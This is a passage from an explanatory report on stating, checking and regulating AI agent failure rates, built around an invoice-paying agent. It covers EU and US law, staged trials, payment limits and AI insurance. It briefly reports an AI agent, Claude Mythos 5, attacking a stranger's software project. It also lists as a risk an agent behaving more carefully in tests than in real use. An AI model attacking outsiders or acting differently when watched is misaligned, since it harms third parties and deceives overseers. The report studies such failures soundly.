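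Vendors also have a reason to choose vague formats. In Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, academic researchers described a study's result to policymakers either as a number or in words such as "substantial". The researchers preferred words 13% of the time when they earned more for an accurate guess by the policymaker, and about 42% of the time when they earned more for a high guess. The policymakers' guesses were 22% higher in the second case. In a companion experiment with the general public, people with a reason to persuade also switched from exact numbers to ranges. A regulator who asks for an interval should therefore specify how to calculate it.

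### The invoice claim, stated three ways

The bare claim is that the agent makes at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000.

If the vendor reported an interval, it would add that the agent made no wrong payments in 3,000 test invoices, which supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This is already much better, because readers can see that the test didn't establish the claimed rate.

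A full statement would also list what the interval leaves out. The form below combines the practices above and is not an existing standard. Its details are invented.

| Part | Full statement for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Expected result, with all doubt included | At most 3.7 wrong payments in 10,000, or 74 a year |
| Main claim | At most 1 in 10,000, or 20 a year |
| Failure event | Money goes to the wrong account, or the amount is wrong, even if the company recovers it. Late payments don't count |
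| Exposure | One invoice, from its arrival to payment |
| Operating conditions | 200,000 electronic invoices a year from known suppliers. One in 100 comes with a change of bank details, and 5% of those changes arrive by email |
| Agent version | Version 4.2, with a named language model, fixed instructions and tools, and a second check |
| Evidence | 1 error in 1,000 without the second check, which caught nine in ten errors in a trial. No errors in 3,000 invoices with the check on |
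| Interval | At most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, for sampling error only |
| Chance that the main claim is wrong | 10%, in the judgement of the company's own assessor after seeing the evidence |
| Fallback claim | At most 1 in 1,000, with an 80% chance of holding if the main claim fails. Otherwise at most 1 in 100 |
| The statement expires if | The vendor changes the language model, instructions, tools or check; more than 10% of bank changes arrive by email; or the agent makes three wrong payments in its first 5,000 invoices |

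The main assumptions need a table of their own, with the effect on the main claim if each one fails.

| Assumption | If it fails | Wrong payments a year, instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The second check catches nine in ten of the agent's real errors | It catches half | 100 |
| | It catches none | 200 |
| 5% of bank changes arrive by email | Half do | 38 |
| The graders noticed every wrong payment in the tests | They missed 30% | 29 |
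| The agent treats real invoices as it treated test invoices | It is more careful in tests | Unknown |
| Fraudsters don't adapt to the agent | They find a forgery that works and reuse it | Unknown |

The table shows that the company should investigate the second check before the graders. The two unknowns matter most for the 10%, because no calculation from the vendor's tests would reveal them.

The statement begins with the 74 because officials seem to act mainly on the headline figure and overlook the qualifications. The 74 already includes the doubt, so even readers who stop after the first line will have taken it into account. Those who read on will also learn that the agent will probably do better, and what evidence would confirm it.

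The company's assessor estimates the chance that the claim is wrong, because the vendor gains from a low figure. The vendor may well disagree with the estimate. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people tend to trust sources less when experts contradict each other than when they agree that there is uncertainty, so it is worth trying to agree on one statement. If the two sides can't, they should print both figures with the reasons.

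The limit of three errors is a compromise. If the main claim is right, the agent has about a 1.4% chance of making three or more wrong payments in 5,000 invoices. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 88%. A limit of one error would catch a bad agent sooner, but it would also cancel the statement for 39% of agents that fail exactly as often as the vendor claims.

A full statement of the failure probability and the doubts about it takes a page instead of the vendor's one sentence, and some readers will skip most of it. The extra length may do little harm, since Spohn and colleagues found in pilot tests no systematic difference in officials' choices between tables with fewer than 10 facts and tables with more than 20. For a clerk's assistant that only drafts replies to suppliers, giving the probability with an interval is probably enough. The full statement is worth the effort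 when the agent can make irreversible payments.

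## What regulators can do with a claimed failure rate

The European Union's AI Act and the newest American state laws require developers to assess risks, but none of them limits how often an AI agent may fail. A regulator who receives a claimed failure rate must therefore decide what to use it for and how much evidence that use needs.

### Where the law asks for an estimate

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), which suggests measuring it in numbers. The Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, and *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes that these bring in a qualitative view.

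The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring numbers in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under *Article 9*, providers must test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and someone must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act gives no figure for the thresholds or the acceptable risk, so a provider can choose easy thresholds as long as it does so before seeing the results. Before selling a system, the provider must show that it complies, in some cases to an outside body. An agent that only pays a company's bills is probably not high-risk under the Act, so its vendor wouldn't have to meet these requirements.

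Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI have separate duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code they can follow to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable AI could cause. The estimate can be a percentage range, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. Developers also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and may not release a product that fails them. They have to leave a safety margin for possible errors, including tests that underestimate what the AI can do and safeguards that people get around. The chapter doesn't specify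 the size of the margin, but it tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. An assessor needs that record to estimate the chance that a claim is wrong.

The Commission's AI Office receives and checks the developer's report. When the code came out, the office was due to start enforcing the underlying rules in 2026 for new products and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but still supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

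The American state laws rely more on publication and incident reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties of large developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The attorney general can sue |
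| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can sue; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to New York's | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

Developers can do everything in the table without stating a probability. The numbers in California's law describe the size of the harm. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that sent 1 payment in 100 to the wrong account would fall far below those thresholds, so these laws do little for the company that buys it.

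### Should there be a numerical limit?

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) outline a system in which developers estimate the probability and size of each harm, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with a tolerance that society has set beforehand. They present this as one option and leave policymakers to set the tolerance.

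Their case rests on a survey of five industries, all of which combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Banks, for example, estimate the loss they would exceed on only 5% of days, but they also have to show that they would survive a simulated severe recession. An airliner has to be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. The survey therefore supports combining the two methods more strongly than it supports relying on a numerical limit.

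Touzet and colleagues also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. They concede that nobody can do this for today's AI. Even with a proof, the probability would not be zero, because the mathematical description the proof relies on could be wrong.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities…* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, as car insurers do; by calculating from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroid impacts; or by relying on personal judgement. Human extinction through AI has no precedent and no theory to calculate from, so forecasters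 have only judgement to rely on. Those judgements varied widely in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The middle half of the AI specialists' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the trained forecasters gave 1% or less.

A forecaster can greatly exaggerate rare risks and still have an excellent track record over a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

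This argument is strong for events that have never happened but weak against a limit on wrong payments. An invoice company processes 800 payments a day, so a regulator can find out within months whether a claimed rate was roughly right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates based on comparable cases and limit their objection to public policy on existential risk.

One of their points does apply to ordinary agents. They write that no risk model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who adds such a probability is guessing. The invoice company's assessor did indeed use judgement to assign a 10% probability to an error in the vendor's claim. But a regulator could check that figure against how often vendors' past claims proved false, whereas there is no such record for human extinction.

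Some failures can be measured once people know to test for them. Before Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in July 2026, few people would have put a number on the chance of an agent doing so. Researchers have since measured how often different language models try it in simulations. Those rates are useful for comparing language models in that situation, but they don't give the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

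Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. Unreliable forecasts alone don't justify rejecting restrictions, since they could be too low as well as too high. So Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it. In nuclear power and medicine, however, the applicant has to show that the product is safe enough. A regulator can ask a vendor to support its own claimed failure rate without relying on a forecast of extinction.

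### Ranking risks

The evidence a regulator needs depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough estimates, or estimates that are probably too low, may be enough to set priorities, while enforcing a limit may require cautious upper bounds. They warn that many current assessments cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so their totals are probably too low. Such a total can't show that a product is within a limit.

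Suppose a regulator with one inspection team estimates that errors by three AI agents cost customers €40 million, €3 million and €2 million a year. Each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three. The first agent's errors still cost the most, because their lowest plausible cost (about €13 million) is above the highest for the second agent (€9 million). The regulator can therefore send the team to inspect the first agent without knowing the true figures, though it can't tell which of the other two is worse.

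A regulator who wants to rank agents should have them all tested on the same tasks, with the same grader. Large errors in the failure rates matter less for a ranking if they affect every agent alike. They matter much more if each vendor runs its own tests, because the vendor with the most careless grader may report the fewest failures.

### Comparing two versions

Regulators can also use failure rates to decide whether an update to an agent is an improvement, much as nuclear regulators look at the change in risk when a plant is modified. The best evidence comes from running both versions on the same cases.

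Suppose the old version of an invoice agent gets 30 of 10,000 test invoices wrong, and the new version gets 18 wrong. If the vendor used different invoices for each version, this is weak evidence that the new version is better, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time.

Now suppose both versions processed the same 10,000 invoices. Both failed on 15 of them, the old version alone failed on another 15, and the new version alone failed on 3. If the versions were equally good, the 18 invoices that only one version failed on should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 15 to 3 would happen less than 1% of the time, so the new version is very probably better on invoices like these.

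The regulator should still look at the 3 new errors. An update that removes 15 typing mistakes that were noticed late but adds 3 payments to fraudsters may do more harm than good. The comparison also assumes that the grader is equally good at spotting both versions' mistakes. Even a clear improvement doesn't show that the new version's failure rate is within a limit, since the test invoices may be too easy for both versions.

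### Passing a limit

Suppose a payments regulator lets agents send money without human approval only if at most 2 payments in 10,000 go wrong. The invoice vendor claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so the agent passes.

The full statement for this agent gives a 90% chance that the claim is right, an 8% chance that the rate is higher but at most 1 in 1,000, and a 2% chance that it is as high as 1 in 100. The expected rate is then at most

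0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00037

or 3.7 in 10,000, nearly twice the limit. More than half of that comes from the 2% chance of a very bad agent. The agent fails, although nobody has found an error in the vendor's claim.

The vendor can fix this with fairly little work. If clerks check the first 500 payments and all are correct, the expected rate falls to at most about 1.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

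The regulator could instead require 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 2 in 10,000. An agent can pass one rule and fail the other. The last row of the table describes a second agent, with a 96% chance that its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 4% chance that it is 1 in 100.

| Agent | Expected rate, at most (limit: 2 in 10,000) | Confidence that the rate is within the limit (95% needed) |
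|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent before use | 3.7 in 10,000: fails | 90%: fails |
| After 500 clean payments | 1.6 in 10,000: passes | 90%: fails |
| After 7,500 clean payments | 1.1 in 10,000: passes | 95%: passes |
| Second agent before use | 5.0 in 10,000: fails | 96%: passes |

The confidence rule approves the second agent because it doesn't account for how bad the remaining 4% is. It is also slow to approve the invoice agent, because 500 payments are too few to distinguish a rate slightly above the limit from one slightly below it. The expected rate is the better choice for a regulator who cares about total losses across many companies. The regulator would need a separate limit on any failure that could bankrupt a company the first time it happened, because an average over all wrong payments would hide it.

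Whichever rule the regulator chooses, the vendor shouldn't supply the confidence figure. If the vendor wrote 99% instead of 90% and kept the rest of the statement in proportion, the expected rate would be about 1.3 in 10,000, and the agent would pass without any extra testing. The regulator could use its own assessor's figure, or set a standard starting figure for all vendors and let them improve on it with evidence.

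### Setting conditions of use

A regulator can approve an agent for some work and not the rest. This often needs less evidence than an overall limit, because the regulator only has to know where the failures are concentrated.

Changes of bank details are the obvious case for the invoice agent. If the vendor's claim is right, a company that receives 5% of those changes by email should expect 20 wrong payments a year, and one that receives half of them by email should expect 38. Suppose the regulator requires a clerk to phone the supplier whenever a change arrives by email, and the clerks catch every fraud. The expected number of wrong payments would fall to about 18 at the first company and 17 at the second. The first would have to make about 100 calls a year and the second about 1,000.

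Besides preventing a few bad payments, the condition makes the vendor's figure hold for both companies, so the regulator no longer has to know how each company's suppliers send their bank details. The condition would help less if fraudsters responded by breaking into suppliers' accounts, which is a reason to review it when the kinds of incidents change.

Utah's restriction of its acne pilot to topical treatments is a condition of the same kind.

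### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't test a claim from the published percentage alone. The most important thing to ask for is a list of every test the vendor ran, including those it stopped or left out. An agent that fails on 1 in 1,000 invoices has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 without an error. If the vendor runs ten such tests and publishes only the best one, the chance of publishing an error-free result rises to 40%.

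A vendor can also leave failed runs out of a single test's results. For example, it might exclude 60 of 3,000 runs because the agent crashed or ran out of time. If the agent had sent money to the wrong account in 3 of those 60 runs before it crashed, the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, even though the vendor reported no failures.

The EU code goes some way towards this. Developers have to give the AI Office all test results relevant to a systemic risk, explain how they scored the tests, and include at least five random samples from each. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like, but not to check the scoring. If the grader got 1% of runs wrong, five random samples would include a misgraded run only about 5% of the time. A reviewer would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The code does let the AI Office ask for more samples.

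The reviewer also needs the list of assumptions. Under the code, developers should explain their assumptions about how people will use their AI and name foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their safety case. Jackson and colleagues want someone to track each assumption and its evidence, so that a new attack or a more capable language model prompts a review of the estimates it affects. This is better than a fixed yearly review, which could come eleven months after an assumption failed.

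Access to the agent lets the reviewer try cases that the vendor never saw. The reviewer can do this with 500 new invoices rather than another 30,000. With 500, the reviewer has a 99% chance of seeing at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 100, but only a 39% chance if it is 1 in 1,000. A test this small can't confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it can expose a badly wrong claim. That makes it a good check on the 2% case that accounted for most of the invoice agent's expected rate.

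### Who gets access, and what they can publish

Under the EU code, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of their AI, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This doesn't apply to AI that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an already assessed product. The evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

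Two developers have recently gone further in some respects. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access like that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

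Employee-like access is useful because a reviewer inside the company can find tests that the company never published. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for a public authority with a legal right of access, while METR needs Anthropic's agreement. Redactions matter less if the evaluators can say whether the missing passages would change their conclusions.

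These arrangements also cover the developers of language models, not every company that builds an agent on one. A regulator could learn a lot about Claude from METR's work at Anthropic, but not whether an invoice vendor's second check catches nine errors in ten, so somebody would have to review the vendor separately. The experts convened by Jackson and colleagues thought no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. One proposal is to assign evaluators at random, so a company can't choose a lenient one.

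Once the agent is in use, incident reports can show whether the claimed failure rate was right, but the legal definitions are too narrow for most business agents. For example, a few hundred misdirected payments might not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, which defines one as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

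Reports also need to state how many tasks the agent did. Thirty wrong payments would be three times the claimed rate if the agent had paid 100,000 invoices, but far below it if the agent had paid 10 million. Regulators already have this problem with robotaxi companies that report crashes but not miles driven. Agent vendors have less excuse for leaving out the count, because their software can log every task.

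## What deployers can do with a claimed failure rate

A deployer usually knows more than the vendor about its own work and what a mistake would cost, so it can use the vendor's claimed failure rate to estimate its own losses.

### Converting the vendor's figure

The invoice vendor claims that its agent makes at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000, which would be up to 20 wrong payments a year for a company that pays 200,000 invoices a year. But the vendor counts only payments that go to the wrong account or are for the wrong amount. The company also loses money when the agent pays an invoice twice or pays for a cancelled order. If that happens on 0.7 of every 10,000 invoices, it adds 14 errors a year.

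The vendor and the company both count invoices, so the exposure needs no conversion. Their operating conditions differ, however. The vendor assumed that 5% of changes to bank details arrive by email. If 20% do at this company, it should expect 6 more wrong payments, for a total of 40.

Suppose an average invoice is €2,000, the company recovers half the money, and each case takes €200 of staff time. An error then costs €1,200, and 40 errors cost €48,000 a year. The company's clerks make 100 errors a year, which cost €120,000.

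The calculation so far assumes that the vendor's claim is correct. When the company included all its doubt about the claim, it expected up to 74 wrong payments instead of 20. The same two additions raise that to 94, or about €113,000 a year, which is hardly better than the clerks.

The yearly average also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen together. A single cause, such as a bad update, can make all copies of an agent fail at once, which could affect all of the roughly 400 invoices the company pays in an afternoon.

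| | Errors spread over the year | Every payment wrong for one afternoon, once in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per year | 40 | 40 |
| Average loss per year | €48,000 | €48,000 |
| Loss in most years | €34,000 to €64,000 | Nothing |
| Loss from one event | €1,200 | €480,000 |

On the bad afternoon, €800,000 leaves the account before the company recovers any of it, so a company with little cash could fail while waiting for refunds. If the vendor updates the agent every month, one such afternoon in 10 years means 1 bad update in 120. The company can't rule that rate out by experience, because two years without a bad update would support an upper bound of only about 12% per update.

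### Planning a local trial

The company can test the ordinary error rate in a trial on its own invoices. Suppose it could tolerate 1 error in 1,000, because it would save more in wages than the extra errors would cost. By the rule of three, it needs about 3/0.001 = 3,000 invoices without an error to show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is no higher than that. A trial that allows an error or two has to be longer, but a good agent is more likely to pass it.

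| Errors allowed | Invoices needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

The company should choose a row before it starts. If it plans for no errors but extends the trial to 4,742 invoices after seeing one, an agent that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the company is willing to extend twice, the chance is about 9%.

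At 800 invoices a day, the company could finish the shortest trial in four days, but the trial would probably miss the end of the month, when unusual invoices arrive. A better plan is to draw the 2,995 invoices at random from a whole quarter's 50,000, without removing the awkward ones.

A random sample includes few of the riskiest cases. About 30 of the 2,995 invoices would come with a change of bank details, and about 6 of those changes would arrive by email. Even if the agent handled all six correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for emailed changes would be 39%. The company should therefore also test all of the quarter's emailed changes, about 100, and report the result separately.

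During the trial, the agent can prepare each payment while a clerk pays the invoice as usual. The clerks make about 1 error in 2,000, so one or two disagreements in the trial will probably be the clerk's fault. Someone who neither sold nor bought the agent should settle each disagreement without knowing which payment was the agent's. That person should also grade a random sample of the agreements, since the agent and the clerk may both have accepted the same forged invoice.

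After the first error, the company should find the cause and look for the same cause in the other invoices. If the agent misread a credit note, for example, the company can run every credit note from the past year through the agent. The error stays in the count even if the vendor fixes it the same day, and nobody should retroactively exclude credit notes from the trial.

### Extending use in stages

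A trial of this size provides little evidence about failures that are rare but severe. For those, a company can start small and expand as the record grows. Utah's acne pilot does this when it loosens physicians' oversight. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast a company may expand, using a growing fleet of automated vehicles as its main example.

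They don't try to establish a failure rate. They ask how likely the system is to get through a limited amount of further use without a mishap, which takes much less evidence. The assessor supplies one number, *P*, the confidence before any use that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate *q*. After *T* tasks without a mishap, the chance of at least one in the next *k* × *T* tasks is

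(1 − *P*) × *x* × (1 − *x*^*k*) / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *x*]

where *x* = (1 − *q*)^*T* is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record. The assessor doesn't know *q*, so, as usual in conservative Bayesian inference, they use the value that gives the worst result. With *P* = 92% and *k* = 5, the worst *x* is about 0.7 and the chance of a mishap is just under 5%.

An assessor who starts at 92% can therefore be 95% confident that the system will run without failure for five times as much use as it has already completed. After a two-month pilot without failures, that covers the other ten months of the year if use stays constant. If the company adds vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so the same confidence extends only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been running.

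The result depends heavily on the starting confidence.

| Confidence before use that there is no fault | Further use supported at 95% confidence, as a multiple of past use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

Nobody could defend 92% confidence that a language model will never pay the wrong account. Bishop and colleagues think that much confidence that a system will never fail is plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes for obstacles. For complex systems, they allow a failure rate above zero if it adds almost nothing to the risk during a given stage. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident of such a low rate and wants 90% confidence in each stage, which gives *k* = 3, so one test vehicle runs for a month, then three, then nine.

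The invoice company could do the same for a loss of more than €100,000, if limits outside the agent make such a loss very unlikely. It would let the agent pay 1,000 invoices, then 3,000, and then up to 12,000, three times the 4,000 already paid. But the 90% applies to each stage separately, so the chance of a large loss over all the stages could be as high as 20%.

Under this method, a single failure reduces confidence to zero, which is reasonable for a €100,000 loss but not for an ordinary wrong payment. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of making an error in its first 1,000 invoices and a 50% chance in its first 7,000. For ordinary errors, the company should use the updating formula that lowers the expected error rate as the clean record grows.

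The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes.

| Change | What happens to the count |
|---|---|
| New language model, instructions or tools, or wider permissions | Restart |
| Invoices from a newly acquired subsidiary | Restart for those invoices |
| Repair of a known fault | Keep the whole record, including the error, if there is good evidence that the repair did no harm |
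| Lower payment limit, or a new check that can only block payments | Continue |

A company whose vendor changes the language model every month might never get past the first stage. It can ask for contract terms that give it notice of updates and the right to stay on an old version while it tests the new one.

### Limits that hold when the figure is wrong

Some protections work even if the agent fails every time. The table shows what they do in an afternoon when all 400 payments, worth €800,000, are wrong. It assumes that 1% of invoices are above €20,000 and make up a third of the total value.

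| Limit | Most that can go wrong that afternoon |
|---|---|
| None | €800,000 |
| A clerk approves every payment above €20,000 | About €530,000, and no more than €20,000 on any one payment |
| At most €40,000 a day to accounts the company has never paid before | €40,000 to strangers; the rest goes to known suppliers |
| The bank holds payments overnight while a clerk checks 20 of the day's 800 | Nothing, if the clerk notices and the bank cancels the payments |
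| A new version handles only 5% of invoices on its first day | €40,000 |

A payment can be within an agent's limit and still be wrong. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) reports an example from Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti, an identity verification company, in which an agent with a $5,000 limit sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to send. A fraudster can also split a €60,000 invoice into four of €15,000 to stay under a limit on each payment, so a deployer needs a limit per supplier as well.

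The €40,000 limit on new accounts probably gives the most protection for the disruption it causes. About eight changes of bank details arrive each day, and the payments involved average €16,000, so the limit would seldom delay legitimate payments. Money sent by mistake to a known supplier is usually easier to recover than money sent to a thief, unless the supplier goes bankrupt.

Holding payments overnight so that a clerk can check 20 of them protects very well against an afternoon when many payments go wrong. If half of the day's payments are wrong, the chance that the clerk sees no error is about one in a million. The check does little about scattered errors, because if 1 payment in 100 is wrong, the clerk would see an error on only 18% of days.

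Human approval works best when it is rare. A clerk who reviews eight large payments a day can phone the suppliers, but one who reviews 800 will soon click "yes" without reading. Even a careful clerk misses some errors, so approval reduces large losses without ruling them out. All of these limits must be enforced outside the agent, by the bank or a simple separate program, so that the agent can't change them.

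### Contracts and insurance in 2026

A company can try to pass on the remaining loss, for example through a vendor's guarantee, but the guarantee is worth only what the vendor can pay. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a yearly fee of €60,000, it covers an eighth of the afternoon's €480,000 loss. Some vendors insure their guarantees. Munich Re, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, offers to back a vendor's promise about its AI's performance and compensate the customers if the AI falls short. Without such backing, the vendor's own insurance may not cover the guarantee. Armilla, which sells AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, tells vendors to ask whether their professional policy excludes guarantees given to customers.

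Until recently, ordinary insurance policies often didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest exclusion removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. In July nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt it.

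That exclusion matters little to the invoice company, which loses money rather than injuring anyone. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley, meant for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies, could matter more. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A vendor with that wording in its professional policy might have to pay customers' claims itself.

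Cyber insurance leaves a different gap because most policies are written for security events such as break-ins, but an agent can lose money while using access that the company gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers are mostly clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. Some are discussing exclusions for cases where one AI system causes losses at many companies at once, and some may not treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed.

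Specialist insurance policies explicitly cover AI agents. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers claims arising from an agent's incorrect decisions and failures to escalate, with limits of up to $25 million. Because it is liability cover, it is better suited to a vendor whose customers may sue than to a company that has sent its own money to the wrong place.

Cowbell, an American insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that will cover both from 1 January 2027. In one of its claims scenarios, which is close to the invoice example, an agent misreads approvals and pays duplicates and cancelled orders, and a supplier then goes into liquidation with some of the money (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists cover for unrecovered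 funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. A mistaken payment that the agent had authority to make may not fit any of the three, so a buyer should get written confirmation of whether it is covered.

Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, so they use other evidence. Munich Re bases its premium on the quality and stability of the AI's performance, and estimates future failures from past performance data. Cowbell looks at how a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) likewise argues that an agent's autonomy should be a main factor in the price, because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. By that reasoning, the payment limits above could lower the premium even if the vendor's failure rate stayed the same.

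Certification is another source of evidence. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained insurance after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. Its announcement doesn't give the number of failures, but even if there were none, the tests couldn't support an upper bound below about 0.7% on the failure rate in a typical category.

Insurers worry most about many errors occurring together, as in the bad afternoon. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted inspection system that passes a whole defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims. How much the deployer recovers depends heavily on how the policy counts such errors. Suppose the invoice company has to bear the first €50,000 of each incident. It would never claim for scattered errors that cost €1,200 each. For the 400 errors of the bad afternoon, the insurer pays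 €430,000 if the policy treats them as one incident, but nothing if it treats them as 400 incidents.
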